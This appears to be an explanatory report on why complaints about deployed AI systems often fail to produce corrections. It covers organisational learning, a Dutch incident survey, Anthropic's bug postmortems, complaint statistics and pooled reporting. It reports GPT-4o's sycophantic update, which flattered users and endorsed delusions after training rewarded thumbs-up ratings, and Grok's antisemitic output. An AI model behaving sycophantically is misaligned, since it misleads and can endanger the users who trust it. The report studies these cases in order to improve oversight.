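# Why complaints about deployed AI systems often fail to correct them: owners, rollback powers and escalation

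## From report to correction: the steps and what is lost at each

Companies, hospitals and public bodies that use AI systems collect reports of those systems' errors. Customers complain, employees warn a supervisor, users press a thumbs-down button, and monitoring software logs errors. Correction means using these reports to change the system or the way people use it. Research on this process for AI is recent and limited. Much of the quantitative evidence comes from industrial safety and medicine, where researchers have long studied why organisations leave known hazards in place.

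In an invented case, an insurer buys a model that sorts household claims into a fast queue and a slow one. After a few weeks a clerk notices that claims for burst pipes go to the slow queue whenever the customer has sent a scanned letter instead of using the web form, even when the sum is small and the facts are plain. The clerk fills in the internal error form, attaches six examples and gets an automatic acknowledgement. Three months later nobody has refused to act, but the form is still open and scanned letters still go to the slow queue.

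The clerk filed a *report*, which here means any complaint, rating, staff warning or error notice about an AI system in use. The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or service. The software firm that built the model is the *developer*. If one of the delayed customers lives with a leaking ceiling through January because the money has not arrived, that is an *incident*, an event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did. One report can concern dozens of incidents or none, and many incidents are never reported.

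Not everyone would include "or came close to it" in the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act require harm to have already happened. A regulator may need the narrower definition because legal duties depend on it. The wider one is more useful to a deployer, since a near miss can expose the same fault with less harm.

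*Correction*, finally, means a change to the system or its use that removes the reported fault, and it has three parts. *Containment* stops the harm before anyone knows the cause. The insurer could, for example, have a person sort every scanned letter from tomorrow. *Repair* removes the cause, which might be in the model, in the software that turns scans into text, or in a setting somebody chose during installation. *Remedy* helps the people already affected, so the insurer has to find the delayed claims, pay them and compensate customers for what the delay cost them. An organisation can manage one of these and neglect the rest. Improving the model doesn't help customers whose claims were already delayed, and a containment measure that works smoothly removes much of the pressure to repair the cause.

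### Six steps

Between the clerk's form and a correction lie six steps: filing, triage, diagnosis, decision, action and check.

Filing means noticing a fault and recording it where the organisation can find it. Automated monitors do part of this work, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. At the insurer, a monitor for technical errors would not have raised an alert, because the model never crashed and returned a valid queue for every letter.

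The next step is triage, the sorting of reports by credibility, severity and urgency. The clerk's form is one of perhaps several hundred that month, and most of the others are about passwords and printers. AI has no standard severity scale, which Sidhu and colleagues think may make triage hard to compare between providers.

Diagnosis, the search for the cause, requires records of what users did, how the system responded, and who had recently changed a setting or permission. For AI systems, different parties often hold these records. The insurer cannot look inside the model, and the developer who knows the model has never seen the insurer's letters.

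Someone with authority then has to decide whether to act, what to do and who will pay for it. Nothing in the report compels this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes pooling individual users' reports to evaluate AI systems, rests on the hope that reports will lead to action and not sit unused in an online database. It also acknowledges that a developer is not necessarily bound to address the problems the reports reveal.

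Action means carrying out the decision, and here too the deployer and developer have different options. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists options for each in security incidents. A deployer can contain a compromised connection, disable the affected application or coordinate with the provider. The provider can retrain the model, cut off access or return to an earlier version known to be safe. The division is much the same for ordinary faults. The insurer can contain the problem with scanned letters by itself, but if the model is the cause, it will probably need the developer to fix it.

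The last step is to check whether the fault is gone. Public records seldom show this. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started with 9,705 entries from three collections of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them, using one media article for each. They warn that a reported response may be only an announced commitment or advice to users, and that their classification does not verify that anyone carried it out. These collections therefore cannot show what share of reports about AI systems end in a working correction.

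### Fixing the fault and changing the rule

A report can pass through all six steps and still change less than it should. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, gave the classic explanation in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982). He holds that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it can do so in two ways. *Single-loop learning* works like a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm but never checks whether 68 is the right setting. *Double-loop learning* would include that check, and for an organisation it means re-examining the objective or policy that produced the error.

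At the insurer, single-loop learning would mean getting the model to read scans properly. Double-loop learning would start by asking why claims the model cannot read go to the slow queue by default, and who decided that.

Google supplied a real example of the first kind in January 2026. The Guardian had found that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of search results, gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a sick reader might conclude that all was well. Google removed the summaries, but only for specific flagged phrases and not for health searches as a whole, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Storyboard18 relays the Guardian's finding that a reworded query such as "lft reference range" could still bring up a summary, but adds that checks some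 hours after publication found none for any of the variations tested. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) reports that Google would not discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. The removal was quick and seems to have worked for those phrases. Google acted as the thermostat does, removing outputs that breached its policy while leaving the policy unchanged. Which medical questions should get an automatic summary at all is a double-loop question, and nothing in the public accounts shows Google reopening it.

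People argued about the second loop in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes how Grok produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler in July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI deleted the content, suspended the chatbot's text replies for a time and acknowledged that the incident was serious. It blamed a failure of content controls. Critics replied that weakening the guardrails had made the harm predictable. Both sides had the same screenshots, but the company's explanation called only for better controls, while the critics' explanation also required xAI to reconsider its wish for a provocative chatbot.

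The line between single-loop and double-loop learning is not always clear. OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the EU's agency for safety at work, illustrates them with a faulty valve. Replacing it with the same model is single-loop learning, while replacing it with a more suitable type is double-loop. By Argyris's own test, the second replacement also looks single-loop, since nobody has questioned an objective. But the example does show that some corrections fix only the immediate fault and leave the cause of the next failure in place.

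Organisations mostly stop at the shallow kind of correction because, according to Argyris, errors become much harder to correct when the underlying objectives need re-examination or when some person or department will get into trouble. His example is a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that the cure was a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system. Argyris doubted this but helped them get the technical advice. A year later, certain errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden within the new system. Even the managers who had most opposed discussing the rivalry admitted that the system had not reduced it. A better reporting tool may likewise fail to change an organisation that ignores reports.

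### A survey of Dutch safety professionals

The most useful attempt to measure what is lost between report and correction is a Dutch study of industrial safety. *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) divides the path from an incident to preventing a repeat into eleven steps, grouped in four stages. The first stage, investigating and analysing, covers filing, triage and diagnosis. Planning interventions corresponds to the decision, intervening to the action, and evaluating to the check. Each stage depends on the result of the one before. Managers can issue recommendations without a proper investigation, but the recommendations will be worse.

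The researchers emailed all 2,200 members of the Dutch Society for Safety Science and shared the link through their own contacts. They received 649 surveys and used 303, the complete responses from safety professionals in seven sectors: chemicals, construction, energy and waste, food, government, metal and transport. They excluded the rest, including consultants and researchers, whom they could not tie to one sector. For each step, they asked whether the respondent's organisation had formally organised it, with procedures, rules or a division of tasks, and how it worked in daily practice, on a scale of bad, insufficient, sufficient and good. Each respondent also named the worst bottleneck among the steps.

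Incident reporting was formally organised for 98% of the respondents and evaluation for 53%. Between those two steps, the share falls somewhat unevenly as the process goes on.

| Stage | Steps, with the share of respondents whose organisation had formally organised each | Share who thought the stage went well in practice | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analysing | Reporting 98%, registration 96%, setting the scope of the inquiry 67%, fact finding 87%, analysis 74% | 65% | 65% |
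| Planning interventions | Recommendations 77%, priorities 65%, action plan 67% | 60% | 39% |
| Intervening | Communicating the plan 61%, finding resources and acting 57% | 51% | 19.9% |
| Evaluating | Evaluation 53% | 38% | 7.6% |

The gap between procedures and practice was clearest at the start and end of the process. On average, 85% of respondents had formal arrangements for the steps of the first stage, but only 65% thought the stage went well. Drupsteen and colleagues warn that such a gap can give an organisation a false sense that it is learning. The chemical industry was the best organised of the seven sectors and scored higher than the others on most steps, but the sectors did not differ significantly in how well evaluation went in practice.

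The last column of the table holds the calculation for which the study is worth knowing. Because each stage depends on the one before, the researchers multiplied the four shares:

0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.076

The result measures how much of their "learning potential" organisations used, where 100% would mean that an organisation did everything it could with the lessons from its incidents. The respondents' organisations together used about 7.6%.

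If an organisation perfected only the first stage, so that every incident was reported and every report soundly investigated, the 65% would become 100% and the product would rise to 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38, or about 11.6%. That is a gain of four percentage points for a very large effort. Reporting is only one of the five steps in that stage, so a campaign for more reports would achieve even less. Perfecting evaluation alone would bring the product to 19.9%. Improving each of the four stages by ten points would bring it to about 15.4%, more than perfecting the first stage would. Drupsteen and colleagues similarly conclude that organisations tend to work on one or two steps, often the investigation, and that this can raise the total only marginally.

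The 7.6% deserves little weight as a number because it is derived from safety professionals' impressions. The study did not follow any set of reports from start to finish, so the figure does not mean that one report in thirteen led to a correction. The professionals surveyed often run the investigations themselves, which the study acknowledges may have biased their answers.

Multiplying the percentages treats the 60% who thought well of planning as 60% of the 65% who thought well of investigating, but both are shares of all respondents. The calculation is valid only if the stages are independent, so that an organisation that does one well is no more likely to do the others well. They very likely are not. A company with a competent safety department will tend to be good at several stages at once, and the survey's statistics suggest the same, since a single common factor accounts for 70% of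 the variance in the answers about practice. In the extreme case, where everyone who was happy with evaluation was also happy with the other stages, the share of organisations that do all four well would be 38%, five times the published result.

This correction strengthens the conclusion. If the true figure were 38%, evaluation, the weakest stage, would be limiting it, and perfecting the investigation would not raise it. So an organisation that improves only its intake should expect little in return, whether the stages are independent or move together.

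Reporting still matters, because a fault that nobody reports cannot reach the later steps. When asked to name the worst bottleneck, 19% of the respondents chose reporting, almost as many as the 20% who chose evaluation. The calculation applies to marginal changes in an organisation that already receives more reports than it acts on.

A larger reservation is that the study did not examine any of these organisations' use of AI. The nearest figures for AI are much cruder. Stanford HAI reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of organisations that rated their own response to AI incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that rated it "good" fell from 39% to 24%. The later ratings come from McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, of which only about 8% reported any AI incident. That leaves about forty organisations, so a ten-point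 drop represents only four of them. The ratings also cover the response as a whole, so they don't show which step went wrong. The Dutch survey, used with care, is still a better guide to where the losses occur.

### Why the follow-up stalls

The survey showed where the losses occurred but revealed little about their causes. Drupsteen and Hasle (2014) studied the causes in *Why do organizations not learn from incidents?*, using focus groups in seven organisations: four chemical companies, a manufacturer, a contractor serving the oil and gas industry and a construction firm. Each group had about ten members, usually including both operators and a manager. Six of the seven organisations had trouble planning actions, the step that links investigation to improvement. Five had trouble with reporting, four with selecting or investigating incidents, and three with carrying out planned actions. Evaluation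 did not come up in any group, perhaps only because few reports had got that far.

The doctoral thesis *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014), which reprints the study, sorts the causes of failure to learn from incidents into five groups: lack of time, fear of negative consequences, fixed beliefs about why incidents happen, lack of knowledge and competence, and little sense of urgency. Lack of time occurred at every stage, from reading the reports to carrying out the plans, and it often reflects what managers have chosen to pay for.

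At the oil and gas contractor, workers felt that only losers reported, and they did not want to spoil the low accident rate that made the firm attractive to its client. At one of the chemical companies, the person who filed a report was often asked to follow it up, so reporting meant volunteering for extra work. Employees there also noticed that management wanted both as many reports as possible and an incident rate of zero. The construction firm saw each accident as unique and blamed it on somebody's stupidity, so it looked no further for a cause and mainly responded by repeating the existing rules.

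At an oil and gas company with about 350 employees, reports of a pressure problem in the pipework came in every week. Everyone knew the risk, and only a different design or way of working would remove it. Management thought that too expensive and settled for limiting the consequences. "The quick fix often turns out to be the permanent solution", one participant said of the company's habits in general. In Argyris's terms, acting on the reports would have meant reconsidering an objective, the balance between production and safety, which the company did not want to do.

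This evidence may not fully carry over to AI, because it records the impressions of some seventy people in firms that had agreed to take part, and none of the discussions concerned an AI system. Still, time, fear and urgency are not specific to factories. They probably matter at the insurer too, where the clerk may wonder whether the next form will bring a reply or just another task. The comparison is weakest for diagnosis. An engineer can take a valve apart, but a deployer usually cannot open the model it has bought, so more may be lost during investigation for AI than in the Dutch factories.

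A chemical company with about 250 employees ran a successful campaign to increase reports, but so many arrived that the manager in charge of safety could not read them all promptly. With no criteria for choosing among them, the manager skimmed the titles, which the employees had written themselves. One report with a very common title described an incident that deserved an investigation but did not get one. A single case proves little about how often this happens, but it shows that a reporting campaign can lead a manager to overlook the kind of report it was meant to bring in.

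In a second case at the same company, an employee reported an incident, and the company analysed it and decided on improvements but did not make them in time. A similar incident followed, which the improvements could have prevented. The focus group attributed the delay to having too many actions, too small a budget, no order of priority and nobody who felt responsible for getting the actions done.

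## Telling real faults from noise in user reports

The safety manager at the chemical company had too many reports to read, but could assume that each described something that had happened. Anyone who sorts reports about an AI system must first decide whether there is a fault. When a user writes that an assistant has got worse, a server may be failing, or the user may have had a run of bad answers from a system that works as well as it did last month.

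Triage can fail by sending engineers after faults that do not exist, or by dismissing a real fault as normal variation. Requiring stronger evidence saves engineers' time but lets more real faults through. The more severe the fault, the less evidence should be required. If a chatbot has told one patient to stop taking a medicine, nobody should wait for a second report. For milder faults, reports need to be counted, because any single bad answer could be chance.

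A language model usually draws each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. A large service also runs many servers, versions and settings at once, and a fault in one of them affects only the users assigned to it. Those users seldom know which version or setting they had, so their complaints lack the detail an engineer needs most. The insurer's clerk was in a better position to report a fault, having noticed what the misplaced claims had in common and attached six examples for somebody else to try.

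### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes user reports of real faults that the company could not at first distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began receiving reports of worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025, but it opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It found three bugs, all in the infrastructure that delivers the models to users.

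The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, the service sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. One user could therefore get bad answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

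On August 25 a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. A reply to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might have obvious syntax errors. Within about a day, new code for choosing the next word exposed an old flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The flaw sometimes excluded the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the flaw, but Anthropic thought it had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround. The compiler bug was hard to study because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

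Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final answer can miss a mistake that a user watching the work would see. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

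The reports seemed to contradict one another. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% through Google's, and the other two bugs did not affect those platforms. Users who disagreed online about whether Claude had deteriorated could both be right about their own experience. When complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, Anthropic did not immediately connect the two, because the change was routine and the company had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

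Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. There is a good reason for these controls, but because of them, a user's report can be useful both for alerting engineers to a problem and for giving them access to the conversation in which it happened.

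User reports also helped after the investigation had begun. Anthropic says that descriptions of specific changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses helped it isolate the bugs. On September 4 it rolled back the code that had triggered the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5. Engineers then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and rolled back the code there on September 12. Triage can accept weaker proof when a change is easy to undo, and the engineers reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution although they could not reproduce the bug there.

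### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar problem arose half a year later, this time in the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but again could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

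On March 4 Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly reduced waiting, and Anthropic thought the loss worth accepting. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed with the default, and on April 7, after 34 days, it restored the default to high.

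Better tests would not have caught this, because the tests had already measured the effect and the dispute was over what to do about it. In Argyris's terms, the complaints raised a double-loop question about what the default was meant to achieve. Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true even though a user who suspected a deliberate change to the product would have been right.

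A real bug appeared in Claude Code on March 26. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time and cost. Instead it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the same bug also caused seemingly unrelated complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

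The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several layers of tests and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. One was a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug 15 days after the release, on April 10. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

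The last change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on April 16 to the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave in a product. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Because users were complaining, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One evaluation revealed the fault, a 3% drop in performance, and they removed the instruction on April 20.

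| Fault | Time to reversal or first repair | What users could notice | Detail that separates affected sessions from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error, 2025 | 30 days | Poor answers, often through a whole conversation | Group of servers |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | 8 days | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors | Chip type and configuration |
| Compiler bug, 2025 | About 10 to 18 days, depending on the model | Erratic quality | Chip type, software version and batch size |
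| Lower default effort, 2026 | 34 days | Less intelligent answers | Effort setting |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits used up quickly | Whether the session had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief, 2026 | 4 days | Poorer code | Version of the system prompt |

The last column is inferred from the two postmortems, and users can see almost nothing in it. The postmortems are first-hand evidence about AI systems, but both are a company's account of faults it had found, so they cannot show how many similar faults were mistaken for noise. Anthropic also ran the servers, wrote the software and employed the engineers. An insurer using a bought-in model would have fewer ways to check whether a reported fault was real.

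### How many sessions it takes to see a fault

Some arithmetic shows why a small fault can go unrecognised for weeks. Suppose that users complain after 1% of ordinary sessions and after 5% of the sessions in which a fault strikes. (Both rates are invented for the illustration.) If the fault reaches 0.8% of sessions, as the routing error at first reached 0.8% of requests, the overall complaint rate becomes

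0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%

Of every 1,000 complaints, about 39 then come from affected sessions, or one for roughly every 25 ordinary complaints. When 16% of sessions are affected, the overall complaint rate is 1.64%, and almost half the complaints come from affected sessions. On these assumptions, most people who complained about Claude in early August 2025 would have been complaining about something other than the routing error, so Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting the complaints looks less like carelessness.

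Counting complaints before and after a suspected change can reveal the fault, given enough sessions. A standard approximation for the number needed in each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sessions needed.

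| Comparison | Complaint rates | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, with 0.8% of sessions affected | 1% and 1.032% | About 1.5 million |
| Before and after, with 16% of sessions affected | 1% and 1.64% | About 5,000 |
| Unaffected servers and affected servers | 1% and 5% | About 280 |

A large service may well have 1.5 million sessions in each period, but the test would still show only that the complaint rate had changed, not why. A price rise, a school holiday or an angry post that spreads online could easily move the rate by three hundredths of a percentage point. Comparing servers over the same days avoids much of this problem, since a holiday affects all of them.

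If 0.8% of sessions are affected, it takes about 35,000 sessions to collect 280 affected ones. That is a small number for Anthropic, but a deployer with 2,000 sessions a week would need four months. With the before-and-after method, that deployer would need more than fourteen years for each period. The formula is also rough at this sample size, because 280 ordinary sessions produce only about three complaints, and an exact test would require somewhat more than 280 affected sessions.

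Engineers also don't know beforehand which servers to compare. An engineer who checks fifty combinations of chip, version and setting at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Cutting the permitted false-alarm rate for each comparison to 0.1% solves most of that problem and raises the requirement from 280 sessions to about 610, still tiny beside 1.5 million. A harder problem is that different servers may have different users. If professional programmers complain five times as often as casual users and mostly use one version, that version will look faulty when it is not. The comparison works best where the service assigns people to servers roughly at random.

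Every report should include the version, the settings and the route through the servers. The system should record these details itself, since users cannot see most of them. It must also record them for sessions without complaints, so that engineers can calculate a complaint rate. These records can also ease the privacy problem, because an engineer can count complaints by server without reading anyone's conversation. They will still miss faults that depend on unrecorded details. Before March 2026, for example, few people would have thought to record whether a session had been idle for an hour.

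The text of complaints can also help reveal a fault. Suppose the extra complaints in the example all mention foreign characters in an English answer, and that ordinarily only one session in 10,000 produces such a complaint. If we count only those complaints, about 40,000 sessions per period are enough to detect the fault at 0.8%, without any information about servers. Specific complaints like these have a much lower background rate than "it got worse", so a form that asks what happened is more useful than a thumbs-down button alone.

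### Pooling reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes a mechanism for doing this kind of counting continuously. People who use or are affected by a particular system report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns in the pool lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.

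The content of a report depends on the harm. A report about a bank's loan algorithm might contain the applicant's demographic details and a claim of discrimination, while a report about ChatGPT might contain a transcript with a note. In a working example, clinicians in a hospital system report on an AI scribe that drafts their medical notes. Their reports include their comments, the scribe's text and the history of their edits. The researchers grouped recent feedback by similarity and looked for types of error that could endanger patients. A hospital that knows of such an error can inform the supplier and tell clinicians when not to rely on the tool. The insurer in the invented case could do much the same with its clerks.

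An administrator looking for one particular harm can use a formal statistical test to decide when to investigate. The loan example uses a sequential test, which checks the data repeatedly as they accumulate and limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period. By contrast, an ordinary test at the 5% level, run on a fresh batch of reports every day, has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a month when nothing is wrong. The administrator investigates when the sequential test rejects the assumption that no group suffers disproportionate harm. Free-text comments fit such tests less well, and combining the two remains a research problem.

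The best evidence for pooling comes from medicine. VAERS, the US system for reports of health problems after vaccination, looks for problems that turn up more often than usual. Doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was largely confined to younger men. The paper suggests that routinely breaking the reports down by age and sex could have identified this group sooner. Reports about Claude could be broken down by server and version in the same way.

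It contrasts this with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the company concerned and requires it to respond. The emphasis is on individual cases. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, but the paper reports no known enforcement or legislation that resulted from their findings. Its evidence on that point is thin, and complaints handled individually may still be handled well. But a bank could answer a thousand customers without noticing that they all had the same problem.

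Social media already crudely pools user complaints. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and endorsed their delusions. Complaints spread on X, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release. The paper conjectures that likes and reposts helped by showing that many people had the same problem. It compares this with reports on Reddit, at about the same time, of people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had fed "spiritual delusions", which brought no comparable public action. The comparison proves little, as the paper partly acknowledges, because one fault had an easy remedy and the other probably did not. But it does point to a bias towards faults that are entertaining to share, as the flattery was in screenshots, and against even serious faults that affect few people and are dull to read about.

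Formal reporting mechanisms are also biased, because reports come mainly from people who think something went wrong, and only from those who know the mechanism exists and have time to write. Some groups report less often than others, so report counts may understate the harm to them. Campaigners can also flood the mechanism with reports, as they do with hostile reviews of films and games. Statistical corrections exist for some of these biases, but they depend on assumptions about who reports and why.

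Whether a developer or an outsider administers the reporting system, there are drawbacks. A developer has the best records and can change the AI system, but it can also define the scope narrowly or withhold embarrassing findings. An outsider can apply public pressure but sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as an outside check on Uber, no longer exists. The paper found no full public reporting mechanism in mainstream use for AI systems, so its case for one rests mostly on evidence from vaccines and other neighbouring fields.

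### When the fault is not there

Complaints that a model has got worse can also be mistaken, even when the people making them are careful and honest. If a model fails at 10% of tasks every day and a million people each give it twenty tasks, the average person will see two failures. About 43,000 will see five or more, and any of them could reasonably conclude that the model had suddenly got worse. If a few hundred of them post about it, they will find one another's posts, and each report will seem to confirm the others.

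Public rankings can mislead in the same way. Many use Elo, a method from chess that scores a model by its wins and losses against others. When stronger models join, an older one loses more often, and its score can fall even though nobody has changed it. To show that a model has really declined, someone has to run the same tests on it under the same conditions at different times.

Keeping conditions the same is difficult when one name covers several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety documentation, announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users. People who chose GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or in ChatGPT Work still got the earlier version. The document called the two versions July and August, but a customer who reported a fault in "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August would not have told the engineer which one they had used.

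*ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a complaint posted on OpenAI's community forum in September 2026, describes tasks that used to take noticeable processing time but now sometimes came back almost at once, with much poorer results. It mentions other users who had inspected the technical data of their requests and believed that a smaller model was answering. The writer acknowledged that an ordinary account gives no way to verify OpenAI's internal routing, but was confident that the change was sudden and reproducible.

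The user also complains in the post that regular chat and Work behaved very differently on the same account. In August, at least, OpenAI was serving different versions in the two under one name, so a difference between them would not have been surprising. That would not explain a sudden change within regular chat, which could have come from a smaller model, a lower effort setting, a bug of the kind Anthropic found or a run of bad luck. The user cannot tell which. OpenAI could quickly narrow down the possible causes if the report recorded which version had answered and at what effort setting.

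The writer separated what happened from the theory about why, as a good fault report should. People triaging reports should do the same. In 2025 Anthropic had to deny the theory that it lowered quality when demand was high. Anyone who had dismissed the complaints along with that theory would have missed three real bugs.

A person with a grievance can now use a chatbot to produce a fluent, detailed report in a minute, or twenty reports in different words. Some will be better than what the person would have written alone, and a customer who struggles with formal English may get a fair hearing for the first time. But detail used to be a rough sign of credibility because it took effort, and it is a weaker sign when a chatbot supplies it.

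Extra complaints also make small faults harder to detect. Suppose that AI-written complaints double the ordinary rate in the earlier example from 1% to 2%, while the fault still adds four percentage points in the sessions it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of sessions, detecting it by comparing periods now takes about 3 million sessions in each, twice as many as before. Comparing affected with unaffected servers takes about 370 sessions in each group, up from 280. These figures hold only if the organisation counts sessions with a complaint, so that twenty complaints about one conversation count once. Linking each complaint to the logged session makes this possible, and lets an engineer check the complaint against what the system did, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

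## Why managers discount reports they have received

Suppose the clerk's report reaches the insurer's head of claims, who reads the form, looks at the six examples and agrees that the model mishandles scanned letters. But the head of claims also has a chart showing that the average time to pay a claim has fallen by a fifth since the model arrived, and a plan to extend the model to car claims in March. The form stays open even though nobody has hidden anything or misunderstood the fault, and each week's delay has a reason that sounds sensible.

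A manager can defend the chart whether or not it is accurate. If the board asks why the company kept using the model, it will probably accept a 20% improvement as an answer. Six letters and a clerk's opinion look weak by comparison, although they are much better evidence of how the model handles scanned letters, which are too few to affect the average.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o before the company released it in April 2025. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and in this case it included fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the release went ahead.

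The problem began in training. OpenAI updates a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

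An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose that the software scores each answer as

score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

where w is the weight of the thumbs. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. When w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. When w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when w passes one third, and nobody has to have decided that flattery is good. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it also suspects the changes it made to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

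OpenAI then tested the model. Results were generally good in its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. They also looked good in the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. None of the expert testers who talked to the model explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

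The company had to choose whether to act on the testers' unease or on the measurements. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and it now calls this the wrong decision.

Ratings are reports too, and OpenAI gave a great many quick ratings more weight than a few expert opinions. It used the ratings both to train the model and, in the A/B test, to judge it. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, so the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed. The testers judged the model by a different standard, but they had no number to offer and no formal power to stop the launch. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, while its review of general behaviour was, by its own account, less robust and less formal.

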